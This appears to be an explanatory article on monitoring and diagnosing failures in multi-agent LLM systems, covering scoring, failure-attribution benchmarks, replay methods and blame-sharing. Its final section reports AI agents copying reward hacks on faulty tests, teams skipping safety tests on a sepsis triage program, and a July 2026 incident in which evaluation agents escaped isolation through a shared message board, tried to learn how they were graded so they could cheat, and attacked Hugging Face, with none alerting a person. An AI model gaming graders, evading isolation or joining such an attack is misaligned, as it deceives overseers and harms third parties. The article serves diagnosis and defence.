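A final-answer score grades only the result, while step-level scores grade each agent's output separately. The two can disagree even when both are accurate. For example, on most days the records agent can read last night's copy of an order and still report the right amount, because the order hasn't changed since. The refund is then correct by luck, and a final-answer score doesn't reveal the problem until an order changes.

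Repairs hide errors in a similar way. In the five-agent chain with a repair rate of 50%, about 15% of the correct final answers came after a later agent fixed a mistake. If the first agent's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the chain's success rate falls only from 91.1% to 90.9%. The operator would hardly notice the decline until someone removed or replaced the agents that were fixing the errors.

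A quality score for the final text may not measure accuracy at all. Singh and Pawar ran their report-writing agents without checks, with a check of the final report, and with a check at each handoff. In each check, a program compared the figures with reference data.

| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
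| Reports with no surviving wrong figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score for the report (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The most accurate reports got the lowest quality score, which measured internal consistency. Singh and Pawar attribute this partly to gaps where the check removed a wrong figure and the next agent failed to insert the right one. Some of the difference is probably due to chance. The check at the end could detect errors but not correct them, so the first two columns describe essentially the same process, yet their quality scores differ by 0.28. Because the final check couldn't correct errors, the experiment shows the value of correcting errors early more than the value of detecting them early.

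### Wasted work in a three-agent system

Final-answer scores also leave out how much computation a run used. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (June 2026), Li, Yan and colleagues studied a system in which an orchestrator, a search agent and an execution agent answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Each run was limited to eight orchestrator steps. The system produced a usable answer in 98 runs and failed in 67.

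While the agents worked, the system checked the trace for warning signs, such as repeated actions, searches that found nothing new, a series of tool failures, missing evidence, or heavy resource use without progress. At least one warning appeared in 56 of the 67 failed runs. On average, those 56 runs used 58.1% of their tokens after the first warning.

That percentage is an upper limit on what an operator could save by stopping these runs at the first warning. The paper's totals imply that 27 of the 98 usable runs also triggered a warning, so a rule that stopped every warned run would have lost those answers. Usable answers weren't necessarily correct. A language model compared 30 of them with the reference answers and judged only 12 to be right. The paper's formula for wasted computation counts only runs without a usable answer, so it would not count the work behind the other 18 as wasted.

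Three of the runs show how little the final status and the tools' error messages reveal.

| Run | Final status | Tool calls | Tokens | Support for the answer in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the same search and reopened the same pages | Failed | No errors | 11,749 | Near zero |
| Searched for a restaurant but opened only a shop's product page | Usable answer | No errors | 9,534 | Near zero |
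| Failed three times to run code after finding good sources | Usable answer | Three errors | 8,869 | 68% of sentences |

Li and colleagues also piloted an intervention on ten medium-difficulty questions, in which the orchestrator had to vary its searches after a loop warning and open a source after a warning about missing evidence. Eight of the ten runs gave usable answers, compared with 53 of 86 in the main experiment. This could be luck, since a system with the original success rate would do at least that well about one time in five. The share of tokens spent after the first warning in failed runs fell from 63.8% to 30.4%, but the 30.4% comes from a single run. The pilot shows that an orchestrator can respond to such warnings during a run, but it doesn't yet show that responding saves money or improves answers.

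These signals take little compute, so a system can run them on every step, while a judge model would add a model call each time. Li and colleagues therefore suggest using the signals throughout and sending only doubtful runs to a judge. Finding the agent responsible for a failed run takes further work.

### What a single trust score conceals

Some monitoring products combine many measurements into one number. The choice of weights can decide which agent looks better, as in this invented comparison.

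| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 100 | 90 |
| Successful tool calls | 98 | 85 |
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 |
| Score with equal weights | 86.0 | 88.3 |
| Score with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 91.4 | 88.5 |

With the second set of weights, an agent that gets 40% of its answers wrong earns the higher score. Measurements that are easy to collect can dominate such a score simply because there are more of them.

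*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes a real example from a Chinese software company, a "Trust Margin" that combines 20 signals in five layers into a score from 0 to 100. An operator can look up which layer caused a drop, but the score is designed not to move much when one signal changes briefly, to avoid false alarms. If the 20 signals were weighted equally, a fall from 90 to 0 in one of them would lower the total by only 4.5 points. The system also adjusts its weights to operating conditions, so a score of 80 may describe different states on a quiet day and a busy one.

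The system forecasts its own score eight hours ahead, and 99.65% of the forecasts were within ten points of the later score. The test didn't compare forecasts with wrong answers, so it shows that the score is predictable but not that it measures reliability. Only two episodes of degradation occurred in the 15 days. About three quarters of the forecasts were too optimistic, which Liu says was intentional, to avoid worrying operators unduly. The most accurate forecasting method predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, but always predicting a fall would have done equally well, because the score fell in 76.8% of cases.

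## Working out which agent caused a failure

Suppose the shop has discovered that the $180 refund was $60 too high, and an engineer has the complete trace. The engineer now has to find out which agent caused the failure and at which step, a task researchers call failure attribution. All the methods for this task start from a run already known to have failed, so they don't help an operator notice a failure.

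### Two rules for naming the cause

Most researchers count a step as a cause of the failure if the task would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the run continued from there. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), several steps in one run can meet this condition. Researchers usually choose the earliest, which they call the decisive error, and attribute the failure to the agent that acted at that step.

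The decisive error often comes well before the failure becomes visible. In the refund, the failure became visible at the $180 payment, 7.7 seconds into the request, but the records agent had made the decisive error six seconds earlier, when it queried last night's copy.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which introduces a benchmark called TraceElephant. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching a mistake and misses it, they blame that agent, because the run could still have been saved until then. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and they blame the verifier that should have caught it two steps later.

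The two rules can identify different agents in the refund example. Suppose the orchestrator is instructed to confirm that an order's figures are current before it requests a payment. It accepted a summary with no date, so it didn't follow that instruction.

| Rule | Step | Agent blamed | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Lookup in last night's copy | Records agent | Make the agent use the live database |
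| Missed check (TraceElephant) | Payment requested without checking the figures | Orchestrator | Enforce the check in code |

Either answer is reasonable, and the shop might want both repairs. But if checking hadn't been the orchestrator's job, TraceElephant's rule would also identify the records agent. The answer can therefore depend on one sentence in a prompt, and the shop's trace doesn't include prompts.

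Both rules also require judgement. The orchestrator's first request came before the lookup, and the refund would have been right if that request had mentioned the live database. The request counts as the earliest decisive error only if leaving out that detail was a mistake. TraceElephant's formal definition is stricter than the rule in words, because it requires every possible continuation after the decisive step to fail. Taken literally, it would make the payment itself the decisive step, since the payments agent might have checked the live balance without being asked. In practice, annotators have to decide what each agent could reasonably have been expected to do. Under either rule, they cannot attribute the failure to the developer who gave the lookup tool access to last night's copy, because the developer took no step in the run.

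### Who&When and three ways to read a log

Who&When, published in 2025, was the first benchmark for failure attribution in systems of language-model agents. It contains 184 failed runs. A program automatically assembled the teams of agents behind 126 of them, and the other 58 come from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Runs by the automatically assembled teams average about nine steps, and Magentic-One runs average about 50. Three experts labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step. The logs contain what the agents wrote, but not the prompts and messages they received.

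The benchmark's creators tested three ways of presenting a log to a language model:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it considers decisive, so it never sees what followed.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. A 50-step log takes about six decisions, and each one is made with less of the surrounding text.

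The table gives the results for GPT-4o when it didn't know the task's correct answer, as listed by Sun, Li and colleagues, in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*. The figures for random guessing come from Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*

| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
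| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole run at once found the right agent about half the time. But on the short runs, a random guess found the right step more often than any of the three methods. Finding the agent is easier than finding the step because an agent usually acts several times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that agent accuracy and step accuracy don't necessarily rise and fall together.

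In each of these methods, the model reads the log and estimates which step would pass the test in the definition, as *Who Broke the System?* (2026) explains for a similar method. None of them performs the test by correcting a step and running the system again.

Some of the poor results can be explained by how the model was prompted. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and reminded the model of the human annotators' instructions. GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long runs rose from 6% to 24%, in a version of the test where it also saw the correct answer. Sun and colleagues had the model draw up a shortlist of suspicious steps and then choose from it. This found the right step in 27.8% of long runs and 33.3% of short ones with GPT-4o, and in 39.7% of short ones with DeepSeek-V3. A random shortlist reached 31.8% on the short runs, so most of the gain there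 had little to do with which steps were on the list. On the long runs, the random shortlist reached only 14.8%.

A smaller program can also find the source of a failure without generating any text. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports better step accuracy than the language-model methods on Who&When, with 79% less computing time than the fastest of them.

Uncertain labels limit how well any method can score. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the long runs and found the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. In seven of the uncertain cases, the reviewers could see no clear error at the labelled step, so a model that disagrees with the label there may well be right.

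### TraceElephant and the value of complete traces

Who&When leaves out the input each agent received, which an engineer debugging a system can normally see. Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to measure how much this missing information matters. They sent all requests to the language model through a relay that recorded each request and its reply. Of 380 runs, they kept the 220 that failed.

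| System | How it organises the work | Tasks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | Assembles a new team of agents for each task | General questions, often with web research | 85 |
| Magentic-One | An orchestrator directs a fixed team | General questions, often with web research | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | One agent with modules for planning and using tools | Software repairs | 44 |

A fifth of the failures therefore come from a single agent, and there the benchmark asks which module was responsible.

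Three people with experience of debugging such systems labelled the failures. In the first round, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Krippendorff advises drawing only tentative conclusions from values between about 0.67 and 0.80, and none from lower values. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the final labels are unanimous, but some may be only one of two defensible answers.

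The main method tested was a language model that had tools for looking up individual steps and was given the correct answer to the task. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the trace to see how the model's accuracy changed. Metadata here means the task description, the agents' configuration, and the system's design and code.

| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
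| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that complete traces improve accuracy by up to 76%. This is the relative gain. Accuracy rises from 17% to 30%, which is 13 percentage points, or about 29 of the 220 failures. They also call the reverse change a 76% drop, but it is a 43% drop. For naming the agent, the relative gain is 22%.

Part of the benefit comes from how the benchmark defines blame. Whether a checker failed at its job depends on its instructions, which are in the inputs and metadata that the annotators saw when they labelled the runs. In the refund case, a model that saw only the agents' outputs couldn't know that the orchestrator had been told to confirm the figures. More generally, Wang and colleagues note in their survey of agent logs that a detailed log may not contain enough evidence for a diagnosis.

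Even with complete traces, the method missed about seven decisive steps in ten. Chen and colleagues divided Magentic-One's failures into three equal groups by how early the decisive step came. The method's accuracy was 8% in the earliest group, 19% in the middle and 52% in the latest. They suggest that early errors are harder to find because a poor plan often shows no effect until much later, whereas a late mistake tends to leave a visible contradiction nearby. The records agent's lookup is one of these harder errors because every step after it looks normal.

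These results are for GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini and four other models. Of those four, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the stronger models, along with GPT-4o, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B were weaker. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do. Accuracy was lower when the model didn't have the task's correct answer, at 59% for identifying the agent and 26% for the step. An operator investigating a real complaint may not have that answer either.

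### Training on planted faults

A model could learn to diagnose failures from examples, but labelling them by hand is slow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, produced more than 2,000 labelled failures automatically, using six multi-agent systems and tasks in coding, mathematics and general assistance. They had two ways of doing this:

1. For a run that failed, a language model that knows the correct answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system continues from there. If the run still fails, the model tries the second step instead, and so on. The first correction that leads to success gives the label.
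2. For a run that succeeded, a program picks a step at random, corrupts it and lets the run continue. If the run now fails, the corrupted step is the label.

They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to find the labelled agent and step. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent, and half depended on how close the model came to the right step. An exact match earned the full step reward, a miss by one step earned 61% of it, and a miss by two steps earned 14%, so the model could still learn from answers that were nearly right.

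The table compares the trained model with others on Who&When, without access to the correct answers.

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.1% | 25.9% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 21.9% | 37.9% | 3.4% |
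| Qwen3-8B before training | 60.3% | 5.6% | 39.5% | 3.4% |

Training clearly helped the small model. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 in finding the step that caused the failure on long runs is much less certain, because it found the step in 12 runs and Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 11. On short runs, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly ahead. Zhang and colleagues also gave AgenTracer's explanations to three multi-agent systems as feedback before their next attempts, and the systems' results improved by 4.8% to 14.2%.

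The automatic labels can be wrong because the published procedure tries each correction only once. Suppose the real error is at step 6, and a run has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck whichever step is corrected. The chance that at least one of the first five corrections appears to work is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the procedure would then label the wrong step. The true rate of lucky successes depends on the task and may be lower.

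Chen and colleagues wanted to include AgenTracer and Ge and colleagues' method in their own tests, but couldn't reproduce the accuracy reported for either.

### Suspicion scores from repeated runs

Engineers have long looked for faults in ordinary software by comparing the parts of a program that run in failed tests with those that run in successful ones. A part that is active mostly in failures is suspicious. *Spectrum-Based Fault Localisation for Multi-Agent Systems* applied this idea to agents in 2015, before they used language models, and compared 42 formulas for the score. A common one is the Ochiai formula:

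score = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *s*))

*F* is the number of failed runs, and *f* and *s* are the numbers of failed and successful runs in which the agent was active. The score is 1 if the agent was active in every failed run and no successful run. Suppose an operator runs the same task ten times and four of the runs fail.

| Agent | Active in failed runs (of 4) | Active in successful runs (of 6) | Score |
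|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet agent | 4 | 1 | 4/√(4 × 5) = 0.89 |
| Translation agent | 2 | 0 | 2/√(4 × 2) = 0.71 |
| Orchestrator | 4 | 6 | 4/√(4 × 10) = 0.63 |

The orchestrator takes part in every run, failed or successful, so its presence is little evidence of the cause. The formula would miss an orchestrator that takes part in all ten runs and gives bad instructions in four of them. The refund has the same problem, because all four of the shop's agents take part every time and each would score 0.63. An engineer would have to score actions instead. The action "look up the order in last night's copy" would score 1 if it occurred in all four failures and none of the successes.

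FAMAS, a method by Ge and colleagues, runs the failed task another 20 times. A language model then converts the logs into a list of which agent did what and with what result. The model also groups descriptions that mean the same thing, because agents rarely describe an action the same way twice. FAMAS then scores and ranks the actions with its own formula.

That formula starts from another standard score, Kulczynski2, which averages the share of failed runs that include the action and the failure rate among all runs that include it. It then raises the score of actions that make up much of an agent's work or that occur repeatedly in the original failed run. With the published settings, the multiplier for repetition is 1 for an action that occurs once in that run and 7.6 for one that occurs twice. This helps when an agent keeps retrying a bad search, but it would be a handicap in the refund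 case, where the decisive lookup happened only once.

On Who&When, FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.6% of runs and the right action in 29.4%. Replacing its formula with Ochiai lowered these figures to 54.4% and 21.7%. FAMAS did better on long runs (41.4% for the action) than on short ones (23.8%), whereas language models reading the logs did better on short runs. A diagnosis took about 105 minutes on average, nearly all of it spent repeating the task and processing the logs.

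A high score shows that an agent is associated with failure, not that it caused it. If an orchestrator calls a troubleshooting agent only after something has gone wrong, that agent will score high even if it causes none of the failures. Repeating a task also requires a safe copy of its environment, because 20 repeated runs on the shop's live system could pay the customer 20 more refunds. If the engineer waited a day, last night's copy would list the correct $120, and every repeated run would succeed.

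### Replaying a run with one change

Replay comes closest to the test in the definition. The engineer restores the run to just before a suspected step, changes something, and lets the agents continue. The engineer can then see whether a different lookup leads to a $120 refund, instead of only arguing from the log that it would.

Ma and colleagues automated this in DoVer. Magentic-One often replaces its plan partway through a task, so DoVer first splits the log into trials, each with one plan and the steps that carried it out. A language model suggests what went wrong in each trial and writes a change to the orchestrator's plan or to one of its messages. DoVer then keeps everything before the change and reruns the task from there three times.

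A suggested cause counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It is partially validated if the agents follow the change and get measurably closer to the answer, and refuted if they follow it without getting closer. All other results are inconclusive, mostly because the agents didn't follow the change.

| Tasks | Trials replayed | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
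|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA (general questions) | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Replaying a run can expose a wrong diagnosis that a person might have believed from reading it alone. In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to the web agent not finding a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which it had already done, and the run failed again. Inconclusive cases can also reveal what the agents lack. In one, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added one and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive.

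A successful replay proves that the change was enough to rescue the run, but not that the changed step was the original mistake. If the engineer tells the payments agent to check the live balance, the refund will be right, even though the payments agent did nothing wrong. Ma and colleagues found that several changes could often repair the same run, so they measured repairs instead of agreement with a single label.

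### Why one successful replay proves little

Agents behave differently from run to run, so a replay can succeed even if the change made no difference. Suppose the records agent picks last night's copy in 40% of runs. An engineer wrongly suspects the wording of the customer's message, rewrites it, and replays the refund from the start. Each replay still has a 60% chance of paying the right amount. There is a 65% chance that at least two out of three replays succeed, which by DoVer's standard would validate the wrong explanation.

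| Chance that a replay succeeds without a useful change | One success in one replay | At least 2 of 3 | At least 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% |

Three replays are a good safeguard if a task nearly always fails, but not if it fails only sometimes. The engineer can also replay the run from the same point without the change and compare the two success rates. If all ten changed replays succeed and six of ten unchanged ones do, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in 12. With 20 replays of each kind and the same success rates, it would arise about one time in 300. Starting the replay after the lookup also helps, because the $180 figure is then fixed and the records agent can't make the run succeed by picking the live database.

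In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much luck affects whether a run succeeds. They ran 200 web tasks on each of three multi-agent systems, using a 2026 DeepSeek model, and collected 536 failures. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings. Of these 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. They had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, so zero temperature alone doesn't make agents repeatable.

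This instability also matters for AgenTracer's planted faults, because a run that fails after AgenTracer corrupts a step might have failed anyway. The risk is probably smaller for its mathematics and coding tasks than for tasks on live websites, which can change between runs.

Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, a replay tool that records every exchange with a model or tool. During a replay, it feeds the recorded answers back to the agents until it reaches the chosen step, and stops if an agent makes a request that doesn't match the record. SymTrace reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of replays, compared with 68.0% of complete reruns. The gain was small partly because most of the suspected steps came so early that there was little to replay. When SymTrace could reuse at least nine recorded steps, the gain was about 26 percentage points.

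They then compared ways of repairing the 536 failures. The first three methods in the table got up to three attempts and the others got one.

| Method | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Run the whole task again | 6.9% |
| Ask the system to reflect on its answer, then run again | 4.3% |
| Get advice from a critic agent, then run again | 3.7% |
| Replay from the last step | 1.3% |
| Replay from a random step | 3.7% |
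| Replay from a step with visible symptoms, with instructions to fix them | 20.2% |

Feedback on the final answer did no better than trying again, which suggests that those repairs were mostly luck. The replay from a random step shows roughly how many failures a single replay repairs without a diagnosis, so most of the 20.2% is probably due to the diagnosis. However, the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of the instructions.

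A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the failure was repaired either. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the agents couldn't extract the weather data from the web pages. A complete rerun gave the accepted answer, 30%, and the benchmark counted the task as solved, but the agents still had no data and said they were relying on general historical patterns.

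Replay also helped a little on TraceElephant. When Chen and colleagues let their method test up to three suspects by replaying the run and watching the next three steps, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3% and agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%.

### Failures that several agents share

Some failures are not caused by any single agent. MAST, a widely used 2025 catalogue of multi-agent failures, lists 14 types in three groups: faults in the system's design or specification, faults in checking the result, and misalignment between agents, which covers failures of coordination.

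Ma and colleagues describe a coordination failure in one of the Who&When runs. The orchestrator told the web agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. A clear instruction would have prevented the failure, but the web agent might also have prevented it by reporting that the control was missing. Ma and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in five of the 14 runs with uncertain labels. In nine, the system had tried several plans, each with its own mistake, so there was no obvious reason to single out one mistake.

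*ASCon* (2026) allows several answers by defining the correct diagnosis as a set of faulty agents, each with its own steps and types of failure. Another approach is to list every error in the run, but *DCFA* (2026) argues for looking only for the decisive error, because it is the most useful place to make a repair.

Another approach is to give each agent a share of the blame. A standard way to calculate the shares is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It is the average amount that each agent's mistake adds to the loss, taken over every possible order of the mistakes.

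In the refund, the records agent's mistake was looking up outdated figures, and the orchestrator's was not checking them. Suppose the orchestrator's check catches 80% of outdated figures. If only the records agent makes its mistake, the expected loss is 20% of $60, or $12. If only the orchestrator makes its mistake, there is no loss, because the figures are right. If both do, the loss is $60.

| Order of the mistakes | Added by the records agent | Added by the orchestrator |
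|---|---|---|
| Records agent first | $12 | $48 |
| Orchestrator first | $60 | $0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $36 | $24 |

The records agent gets 60% of the blame and the orchestrator 40%. If the check were perfect, they would get $30 each.

An equal split can arise in very different situations. Suppose instead that the records agent reports $180, and the payments agent independently ignores that figure and refunds the original invoice, which is also $180. Either mistake alone would cause the loss.

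| | Both mistakes needed | Either mistake enough |
|---|---|---|
| Refund after correcting only one mistake | $120 | $180 |
| Steps that pass the counterfactual test | Both | Neither |
| Shapley value | $30 each | $30 each |

If it takes both mistakes to cause the loss, the shop can prevent it by fixing either one. If either mistake alone is enough, the shop has to fix both, and a search for one decisive step finds nothing. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so the shop also needs the results of the individual replays to know what to repair.

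The calculation soon requires a lot of computing because it needs the expected loss for every combination of mistakes. There are 4 combinations for two agents, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten, and each may need many replays to account for random variation. Sun and colleagues distinguish this kind of accounting from failure attribution because it measures every agent's contribution whether or not the task failed.

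The shares also depend on whom the operator includes. Suppose the check is perfect and the operator counts the developer who connected the tool to last night's copy as a third participant. All three mistakes are then necessary for the loss, so each participant's share is $20, and the agents' combined share falls from $60 to $40.

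## Behaviour that appears only in the group, and detectors that look for it

An engineer who replays a failed run is looking for mistakes by particular agents, but in some failures the agents do things they would not have done alone. An agent that normally follows the rules may break them after seeing another agent do so, and a team may skip a test that any of its members would have run if it were doing the whole job itself. An operator who knows only how each agent behaves alone will then wrongly predict what the group does.

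### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for exactly that input.

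Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. Most used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file of code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

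In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats and varied their number.

| Accepted cheats in the shared file | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 17% | 9% |
| One | 96% | 58% | 86% |
| Three | 100% | 68% | 94% |

Luna's cheating rate was 44% with no cheat in view, compared with 7% when it worked alone. The difference is probably due to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate test, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated. Seeing an accepted cheat did not lead Claude Opus 5.5 to cheat in these tests. It reported the faulty test all 84 times.

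Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the second, no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Group size doesn't seem to cause the cheating, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty file.

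Only code that cheated could pass the tests on the first problem, so an operator watching the pass rate would have seen cheating rise from 11% to 30%. The model and its instructions stayed the same, but the agents had read different code, which an operator can find out only by recording what each agent reads.

Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code in the shared file also cheated. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. A detector that raises an alarm after the work is accepted may therefore be too late to protect the rest of the team.

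The habit also carried over to new problems, but mostly within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This suggests that restarting agents would remove much of the effect. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often such a chain starts in ordinary work.

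### Tests that nobody runs

A group can also behave worse than its members when no agent sets a bad example. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, catching 95% of the cases costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both targets and had to choose between safety and cost.

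In the team version, a project manager split the program into eight modules and gave each to a coding agent that couldn't message the others. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the model alone, or from tests of the team on a different task.

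Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A language model checked the transcripts of every run to see whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams, even though each team had nine agents that could have done them.

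The table shows how much better each arrangement did than the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after statistically adjusting for those three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in points | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
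| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document probably made each agent more cautious in its own module, but it didn't lead the agents to test more. Only the lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the single-agent level on the sepsis task. On the recommender, they did so for every model except Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

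The three behaviours account for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but that figure may be too high. The model that read the transcripts already knew each run's outcome, which could have made it more likely to find neglect in bad runs, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. On the recommender, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

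This kind of failure is hard to see in a trace because all eight modules may be finished and working. The trace lacks a span for a test of the complete program, but an operator will notice this only by checking for one.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of those later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they tried to learn how the evaluation graded them so they could cheat. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for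 the report.

An earlier warning came on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in a shared internal service that agents had also been using to exchange messages. OpenAI investigated, reset the service and restarted its experiments on 7 July. The next day, agents were exchanging messages through it again.

The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of the message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was a set of transcripts of single agents, including their written reasoning. The set began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR found the agents behind only three. OpenAI later found six, and it estimated coverage at roughly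 30% from a larger check of its own.

The search for suspicious content had missed most of the activity. OpenAI then used a simpler rule and collected the transcripts of all agents that had used the message board during the evaluation. This added most of the missing agents and brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

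METR could establish several things only by matching the messages to the agents that wrote and read them:

- One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that went back to it, often through other agents.
- Some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the others. In the agent's own transcript, the result could be a crashed run, and its value to the group appeared only in what other agents did next.
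- Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% within hours, after one agent had found a way in and another had confirmed it.

A detector that compares agents with their neighbours would miss the last of these, because nearly all the agents on the board were doing the same thing. METR also searched for agents that tried to alert a person. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

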